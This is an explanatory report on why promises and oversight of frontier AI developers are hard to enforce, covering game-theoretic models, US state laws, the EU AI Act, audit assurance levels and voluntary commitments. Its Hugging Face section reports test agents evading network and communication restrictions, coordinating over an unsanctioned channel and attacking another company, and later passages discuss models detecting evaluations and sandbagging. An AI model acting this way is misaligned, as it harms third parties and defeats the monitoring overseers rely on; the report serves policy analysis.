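# Commitment and enforcement problems in multi-party oversight of frontier AI developers

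## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what is a commitment problem?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. No single authority supervises these companies. Governments, auditors and evaluators, civil society groups and the developers themselves share the work. An oversight arrangement is any set of rules, promises and checks through which several of these parties watch and constrain a developer. Most arrangements rely on a standard, which is a shared statement of what the developer must do that others can use to judge its conduct.

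Such arrangements face two problems. The parties may disagree about what the standard requires, and any of them, including the overseers, may later prefer not to do what it promised. The second is a commitment problem. A commitment is credible when others can rely on it because the party that made it will still find it best to keep it when the time comes. Even a promise that was sincere when made may not be credible.

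### The parties and their powers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them. Different parties hold these powers today, and no structure connects them.

Developers build the systems, decide when to release them and hold most of the information about them. A developer acting alone can pause its training, delay a release or give outsiders access, but it cannot slow a rival. It wants public trust, but it also wants to stay at the frontier and pay its large bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Developers have tended to keep the main oversight tasks in-house. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five American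 governance proposals. OpenAI's proposal, written in 2023 and now partly out of date, gave most of the work to its own teams, with outside specialists helping to probe the models for faults.

Only governments can turn a standard into law and punish those who break it, and only within their borders. They want safety, but they also want investment, tax revenue and a lead over other countries, and they use the companies' products themselves. Different parts of a government also disagree. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the US vice president favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. Several US states have passed binding laws anyway. Congress could too, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the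 Senate and 290 in the House.

Evaluators test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into computers or whether it lies. Auditors check whether a company follows the safety procedures it claims to follow. Both can inspect, warn and publish, but they cannot stop a release, and in most cases they need the developer's permission to get access. The companies "have all the bargaining power", the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators want time, access and freedom to report what they find, but they also want the developer to invite them back. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

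Civil society includes advocacy groups, academics and journalists. These groups can investigate, keep records and lobby, but they cannot compel anyone, so they rely on influencing voters, lawmakers and customers. Some of their work needs no permission, such as the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms. They usually call for stricter rules than developers do. In 2023 the AI Now Institute and two other organisations proposed that companies should have to demonstrate compliance before and after release, and should give outside auditors full access to their data. Other advocates ask for mandatory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers.

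None of these groups is uniform, and Narayanan and colleagues warn against treating their five cases as representative. Still, they found no consensus among the proposals on which techniques best reduce the risks.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, and no person directed the individual steps of this attack. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability on a set of exercises, some of them possibly unsolvable, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages over a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which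 peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, and it called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident strengthened the case for outside oversight for three reasons. First, OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack for about a week, although an internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity as early as late May. Second, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards, but at OpenAI's request and only for the days from 7 to 13 July. Third, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

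### The arrangements of late 2026

Several arrangements were in force or in preparation by the end of the year.

- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary safety pledges by six companies.
- A presidential order of June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).
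- Tam, in *United States*, lists state laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, some of which have yet to take effect.
- The European Union's AI Act covers large developers and recommends outside evaluation without requiring it.
- Anthropic announced in September 2026 the first partnership for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.
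- The nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws to create independent verification organisations, private bodies that would hold a government licence to certify whether developers meet set safety outcomes.
- Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares to FINRA, the body through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself.

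The companies want to launch that authority by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

### Disagreement, temptation and the later self

An arrangement can fail although everyone acts in good faith. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, five business days. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary list of minimum conditions called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Now suppose that a standard required "adequate time for outside testing". OpenAI could believe that it had complied, SecureBio could believe that it had not, and neither would be lying. (In the end SecureBio got four days, NPR reported. The missing fifth day is trouble of another sort, since nobody can dispute what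 "five" means.)

Disagreement about what counts as a breach does more damage when several overseers have to act together. For example, a regulator, an evaluator and a large customer might each be willing to protest against a breach if the other two did. A lone protester would lose its access or its supplier and change nothing. Each has its own view of what counts as a breach, which the others cannot fully predict. They face a coordination problem because each wants to act as the others do but does not know what they will do. More courage or goodwill would not help them much, because they need to know that they are all applying the same standard.

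Temptation is a different problem, because it arises even when everyone reads the rule the same way. Suppose two developers, A and B, promise to hold back every new model for a month of outside testing. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

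A does better by releasing early whether B waits (4 against 3) or releases early (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both break the promise and end up with 2 each, when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same problem among AI companies, where one that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

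Enforcement means detecting a breach and penalizing whoever committed it. In the table, cheating gains a developer 1 whatever the other does. If overseers catch a breach with probability q and then impose a penalty F, the promise holds when q × F is greater than 1. A penalty of 3 is enough if they catch half of all breaches (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), but too little if they catch a quarter (0.75). Because detection and punishment multiply, even a severe penalty does nothing if nobody can see the breach. Customers could also change the payoffs by shunning a developer that released early on its own. If that developer then earned 2.5 instead of the 4 in the table, each would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait, which would turn the dilemma into a coordination problem.

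Even a developer with no rivals might not keep its word, because the best plan made today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) studies it in governments that choose their policies step by step, and uses a flood plain as one example. It would be best if nobody built houses there, and a government might announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses are built, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees.

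The argument has a short mathematical form. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that people make in them, and S the welfare of society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on p₂. A government that could bind itself in advance would choose p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

A government that waits until the second period to choose p₂ leaves out the last term, which begins with ∂x₁/∂p₂, because no policy can change x₁ by then. In the flood plain example, that term represents the houses that people build because they expect levees. The two choices are the same only if expectations about p₂ don't affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't affect welfare.

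A commitment problem can arise from the order of events alone, even when no one has bad motives. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two economists won the Nobel prize, their result requires neither a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

The same order of events applies to a developer that promises to withhold any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise soon leads customers to trust the company, researchers to join it and lawmakers to hold off. If a model fails the test a year later, the company already has most of those benefits, and withholding the model would cost it revenue. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, even if it was sincere. Reputation reduces the problem, since a company that expects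 to make more promises has something to lose by breaking this one. The size of this effect depends on how the value of future trust compares with the value of releasing the model.

A remedy for one of these problems may do little for another. An honest developer who is unsure what "adequate time" means is not helped by a heavier fine, and developers can still gain from breaking a rule that is perfectly clear. The usual remedy for time inconsistency is to remove the later choice, as a law against building on the flood plain would, or to give it to someone with different incentives.

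### Why an agreement cannot list every case

Removing the later choice means writing the rule in advance. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, such a rule can require the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") or different responses to different circumstances. An unconditional rule is easy to check but will occasionally require something absurd. A conditional rule is more sensible, but its drafters have to foresee the circumstances.

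Drafters of rules for frontier AI often cannot list in advance everything they want to prevent. In December 2026 the signatories of the White House Accord agreed on controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No drafter could have replaced that phrase with a list, because any way on the list would be expected. The July breach is another example. OpenAI had withheld internet access and communication between agents in many of its training environments, and the agents found routes around both restrictions that its staff had not anticipated. A rule written that spring might well have banned internet access, but it would probably not have covered hundreds of separate agents pooling their discoveries and attacking a third company.

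Foresight is only part of the problem. Each further clause takes time to negotiate and covers a rarer case, and the systems change within months. Some terms also depend on facts that outsiders can hardly establish, such as what a company knew and when. For example, a rule might require a developer to report a serious incident as soon as it knows of one. Even under this plain wording, OpenAI could be said to have known in late May, when a team saw some of the activity; on 19 July, when a security alert started an investigation; or on 20 July, when the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

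Economists call an agreement with such gaps incomplete. Honest parties can disagree about what it requires, and a party that wants to cheat can exploit the gaps because outsiders find it hard to tell an honest misreading from a deliberate one. More detailed drafting reduces the gaps but does not eliminate them, so someone needs interpretive authority, the recognised power to decide whether particular conduct breaks the rule.

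## Why is it hard to agree on one standard?

A body with interpretive authority needs a standard to interpret. The parties may not agree on one, even when they all prefer a common standard to none, because they want different versions of it.

### The standards game

Suppose a regulator and a developer both want a single standard for testing new models before release. The regulator prefers a strict version and the developer a lenient one. Each must hire staff and set up procedures before it knows what the other will do. If they prepare for different versions, the regulator cannot use the developer's test results, and both have wasted their effort. In this invented example, each cell lists the regulator's payoff first.

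| | Developer prepares for strict | Developer prepares for lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator prepares for strict | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Regulator prepares for lenient | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither side has a reason to cheat here. If both expect the strict version, either of them would fall to 0 by switching alone, and the same is true of the lenient version. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Agreement is still hard because each side has a reason to hold out for the equilibrium it prefers.

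In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Let p be the probability that the regulator prepares for the strict version. The developer then expects 2p from preparing for strict and 3(1 − p) from preparing for lenient. It will randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the developer prepares for the lenient version with probability 3/5. The probability that both choose strict is 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.24, and the probability that both choose lenient is also 0.24, so they match 48% of the time and fail to match 52%. Each expects a payoff of 1.2 (for the regulator, 3 × 2/5). Either side would do better if both settled on the version the other side prefers, which would give it 2.

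The randomness represents each side's uncertainty about how long the other will hold out, not a literal random choice. The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If each side gets a from its preferred version and b from the other (with a larger than b), the random equilibrium is worth ab/(a + b) to each side, which is always less than b. The probability of failure is (a² + b²)/(a + b)², which rises as a grows relative to b. With payoffs of 9 and 1, the parties would fail to match 82% of the time.

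The parties can talk first, although each has a reason to claim that it will never give way. It helps more if one of them moves first, in public, and cannot easily go back, because the other then does best to follow. Something like this happened among the American states, which share an interest in rules that companies can follow everywhere, without a central authority requiring it. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, but by March 2026 the state had amended it, bringing it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. However, later states that follow the first one also adopt whatever it got wrong.

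### One developer, several overseers

Economists call someone who hands over a task the principal and someone who carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more about its work than the principal does and can use that knowledge for its own ends. The multiple-principal problem arises when one agent answers to several principals who want different things. A frontier developer is in a similar position, although it does not work for its overseers, because it knows far more than they do and each of them can help or hinder it.

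Rules on reporting accidents, for example, differ between jurisdictions. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour limit, but the report goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers to inform the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". One accident could therefore put a developer under four deadlines while its customers want the service restored and its investors want reassurance.

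Having many overseers doesn't guarantee much oversight. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $3 million and its findings are worth $2 million to each of two overseers. The inspection is worth doing for the two together, but neither would pay for it alone, and each may wait for the other to do it. Overseers can also duplicate work if they don't share what they find and each demands its own report on the same subject. A developer can play overseers off against each other, especially when they know little about each other's work. It could tell an evaluator that a regulator's deadline leaves no time for longer tests, and then tell the regulator that outside experts have already examined the model.

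The state legislatures foresaw some of the duplication. In California and New York, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as a substitute. Illinois accepts a federal substitute for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. In each case, a state agency must judge whether the federal rule is "substantially equivalent" or stricter, so the states could reach different conclusions about the same rule. The overseers could also let one overseer act for all of them, a remedy that a later section examines.

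### What four sets of rules require

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging in the state laws, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the three states' laws share most of their definitions but not all of their duties. The European Union uses different definitions.

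| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Became law on 6 July 2026; safety-plan and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| Who has the full duties | Companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
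| Who writes the safety plan | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a voluntary code as guidance |
| Who checks it from outside | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | An independent auditor, every year | Independent evaluators, for companies that sign the code, with exemptions |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations that a computer performs to train the model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the states'. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model presumably carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission is reviewing that threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's stricter rules but outside all three state laws. In the three states, a company with revenue of $300 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would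 have to publish a short report with each new model and disclose critical incidents, but it would not need a safety plan. In the EU, it would presumably have the full set of duties.

Even the shared definitions differ in places. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer if it has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The Illinois definition omits "intends to use", so a company halfway through a large training run might count as a frontier developer in California and New York but not in Illinois.

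The safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, matters most, and in all three states the developer writes it. The plan has to cover ten subjects, including how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it responds to incidents. It must also explain how the company decides that a model has become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. The laws do not set that threshold, so one developer could set it low and another high, and both would comply as long as they followed their own plans. A developer may also change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In terms of the game, the states have agreed on a common form for the plan, but each company still chooses whether its standard is strict or lenient.

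Developers know their systems best, so there is a case for letting them write their own safety plans. A threshold that a legislature fixed in 2025 might make little sense by 2027. Publishing the plans also lets outsiders compare them and criticise the weak ones. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. SB 53 made this existing practice a legal duty, which made the law easier for the companies to accept but did little to settle what a good plan contains.

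The EU has gone further towards a common standard. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to make the models misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* spells out these requirements in a safety chapter drafted by academics and other experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But the code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so the Commission must decide what is adequate.

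Outside checks vary even more. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and to disclose how far they were involved in testing a new model. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The yearly audit in Illinois has no equivalent in either state, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. However, the developer mostly has to comply with its own plan, so a company that carefully follows a weak plan could pass.

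In the EU, companies that sign the code accept more outside checking than Article 55 requires. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must bring in independent evaluators unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that the new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on how the two models score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, so a company claiming this exemption relies on the benchmarks being good.

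### Words that the rules leave open

People differ about how much risk is reasonable and who should bear it, so a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable risk" would leave its meaning almost entirely open to interpretation. New York's governor raised a similar concern when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act, writing that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, like the laws of California and Illinois, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with making a biological weapon or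 a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The definition is far more specific, but it still depends on the word "material". Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of such a disaster from a certain model at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The statutes do not specify whether either risk is material. A developer could honestly treat the lower estimate as negligible, while a regulator considering the possibility of 50 deaths, or 50,000, might not.

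The breach of Hugging Face shows how much can depend on such wording. SB 53 was in force at the time, and it defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which is known to have occurred on the required scale. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the conduct demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

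OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a test designed to elicit hacking, and that finding a way around a network restriction is not deception. A regulator could answer that the test consisted of set exercises and was never meant to produce an attack on another company. It could add that an attack by hundreds of agents without human direction is close to what the legislature feared. Both readings are defensible, so the law might have required a report within 15 days or no report.

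The laws' rules on evidence also contain open-ended terms. SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but companies and auditors have only begun to develop such standards for frontier AI. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. An accuser may therefore have to show what the company believed. New York's regulator has broad power to write detailed rules, which could close some of these gaps in that state.

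### What tests can and cannot establish

Tests cannot yet settle how dangerous a frontier model is. If they could, a standard whose wording is open to interpretation would cause less trouble, because the parties could agree on how much danger there was, even though they would still disagree about how much to accept.

Agreeing on one standard is hard partly for statistical reasons. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would comply with about 3,000 out of a million harmful requests. A cautious regulator could therefore accept that a developer's report of a perfect score is true and still object that the score doesn't rule out thousands of failures. More trials would narrow the range of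 plausible failure rates, but only if they resembled what real users would try. A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous skill is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a more skilled tester might succeed.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. He contrasts them with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is hard to assess because its maker keeps the method secret, so disclosure would largely solve the problem. Rost argues that even full access to a frontier model's weights and training records would not. He compares six oversight arrangements, which he rated alone, and offers the patterns he found as hypotheses. He cannot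 tell whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the systems are so capable or because the institutions are so new. The point about test detection does not depend on his ratings, and it is a serious problem for any standard that relies on observed behaviour.

Accurate test results for one system can also give a wrong picture of the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it happens. Evaluators may study a company's public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test, so a finding can go out of date within days or weeks. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window gets the ability to carry out long chains of actions.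 And a company may protect its public service well but guard the model weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

Weak tests make it harder to agree on a standard because each party can choose the evidence that suits it. The developer can point to the tests that the model passed, and the regulator to the ones that nobody ran. They may also base the standard on things that are easy to measure, such as computing power and revenue. These are poor guides to danger, but a company can usually work out in advance whether it will be over the threshold. California's law reflects this trade-off by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether they still capture the frontier, how simple they are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify them. These aims conflict because a definition based on what a model can do would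 track danger more closely but bring back the arguments about tests.

### AI Assurance Levels

If tests cannot settle the matter, auditors can at least state exactly how much their work supports. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident auditors can be in a conclusion, given the time they spent, the access they had and how much they took on trust. The levels do not rate how safe a company is, so a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

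At AAL-1, which provides limited assurance, auditors spend from a few weeks to a few months on one system. They study its responses to their requests, test several versions, and switch some safety filters on and off. They also see a few internal documents, but they largely accept what the company tells them. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take unusual skill to uncover, systems the company didn't mention, and anything it deliberately hid. The auditors might suitably conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A few assessments have already reached this level.

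An **AAL-2** audit provides moderate assurance. It takes months, and the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of its training records, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests to check that it ran them as described, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm whether the model they examined is the one the public uses. They can detect negligence and the selective reporting of good results. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

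At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors work with the company for several years and may examine any system, document or decision. They have full access to the models, monitor them continuously and account for the company's use of computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company has to fund the audit. It would catch most concealment, but not a conspiracy among several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment, so a very sceptical outsider would not rely on this level when the stakes are extreme. The proposal's guess was that AAL-3 would be ready in early 2027 if large investments were made soon.

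At the top level, **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that a powerful and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen audit teams make unannounced inspections, test the chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The aim is enough confidence to support an arms-control treaty, for example between the United States and China. Such audits should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, although unforeseen methods of evasion could still defeat them. Brundage and colleagues called this level infeasible at the time of writing and suggested it might become feasible in late 2027 at the earliest.

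By the proposal's rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to hire an auditor in Illinois. For such companies, money is a smaller obstacle than access and the shortage of proven methods. The proposal has more than 40 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it, and some work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be careful with its forecasts of readiness, but it matters less for its definitions, which anyone can compare with what an auditor did.

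The scale deals best with dishonest companies. It is less clear how well it deals with a model that behaves differently when tested, since such a model might fool an honest developer as well as its auditors. The deeper access at AAL-2 and AAL-3 gives auditors more ways to look for this behaviour, such as studying the model's internal workings. Rost doubts that access can solve the problem, and the real disagreement is over whether those methods are good enough. Brundage and colleagues concede that even at AAL-3, the methods for making models behave as intended could still have unknown weaknesses.

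The levels also don't settle how strict an audit should be. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but they decline to say which companies need which level. SB 315 does not name a level either. When its audits begin in 2028, one auditor might spend three weeks on a developer and another six months, and both could report that the developer had "substantially complied". If Illinois required auditors to state their level, readers could tell the two reports apart, but the state and the developers would still have to agree on which level was enough.

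## Why do developers go back on safety promises?

Even if a developer and its overseers agreed on one standard, down to the details of the audit, the developer could still prefer to release a strong new model once it is ready rather than wait. Two rivals that face this choice only once will both break a promise to wait. But real developers face it again with every new model, and fear of what a rival will do next time can make the promise worth keeping.

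### When a repeated promise holds

This example uses the same promise by developers A and B to wait for a month of outside testing, but each round of the game is now one generation of models. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases early | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer waits as long as the other has always waited. After the first breach it never waits again.

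Let δ be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth as much as 8 today. Waiting forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The promise holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and this condition simplifies to

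δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The weight δ depends on how patient the developer is and how likely it thinks the race is to continue into the next round. For example, a developer might value next round's profits at 95% of today's and see a 20% chance that some company will have won the race for good by then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so it would keep the promise.

Now suppose a breach takes three rounds to detect. The cheater collects 5 three times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.79. The same developer would now cheat. Slow detection is realistic in the AI race because a company can cut a safety test short, or use a riskier model internally, without its customers or rivals noticing. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders see far less than OpenAI does.

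A larger reward for cheating also makes the promise harder to keep. If cheating yields 9 instead of 5, the threshold is (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, even when rivals notice at once. If the reward is larger and rivals are also slow to notice, the threshold rises to 0.91.

| Lowest δ at which the promise holds | Rivals notice at once | Rivals notice after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating pays 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
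| Cheating pays 9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The prize seems to have grown. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to dominate the market before they sell shares to the public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A short lead may also widen on its own if AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. President Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. A developer that believes him sees a larger prize and has a smaller δ, because there may be few later rounds in which anyone could punish it.

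The model is too optimistic in some respects. Releasing early in every round is also an equilibrium, so even patient developers can get stuck releasing early. A rival punishes cheating by dropping its own safeguards, which harms a public that has no part in the game. A third developer that never promised anything can undermine the agreement between the other two. If one side misreads "adequate time for testing" in good faith, the other may mistake this for cheating and permanently stop waiting. More forgiving strategies exist, but they weaken the penalty for cheating.

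### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults, to share information about risks and to protect their model weights. The White House set up no way to monitor what they did.

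Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only if these showed that the company had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

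The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had had the least time to act. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

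Scores differed even more between commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but many companies got those points automatically because they made no such models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. For offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, the average was 34%. It was only 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for that commitment, but its company scores are consistent only with the lower figure.)

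Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such reports also advertise the product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This pattern roughly fits the repeated game, in which a company has most reason to keep promises that benefit it immediately or that others can check.

The scores do not measure how many promises the companies broke. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, so one that scored zero may have kept its promise without saying so publicly. This matters most for model weights, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Some signatories barely develop models and had few weights to guard. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works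 with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also could not tell whether the commitments had changed any company's behaviour.

The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in February 2025, with thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, which tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies that had published one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that xAI had missed its own later deadline for finalizing its draft policy. xAI published the final version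 in August 2025.

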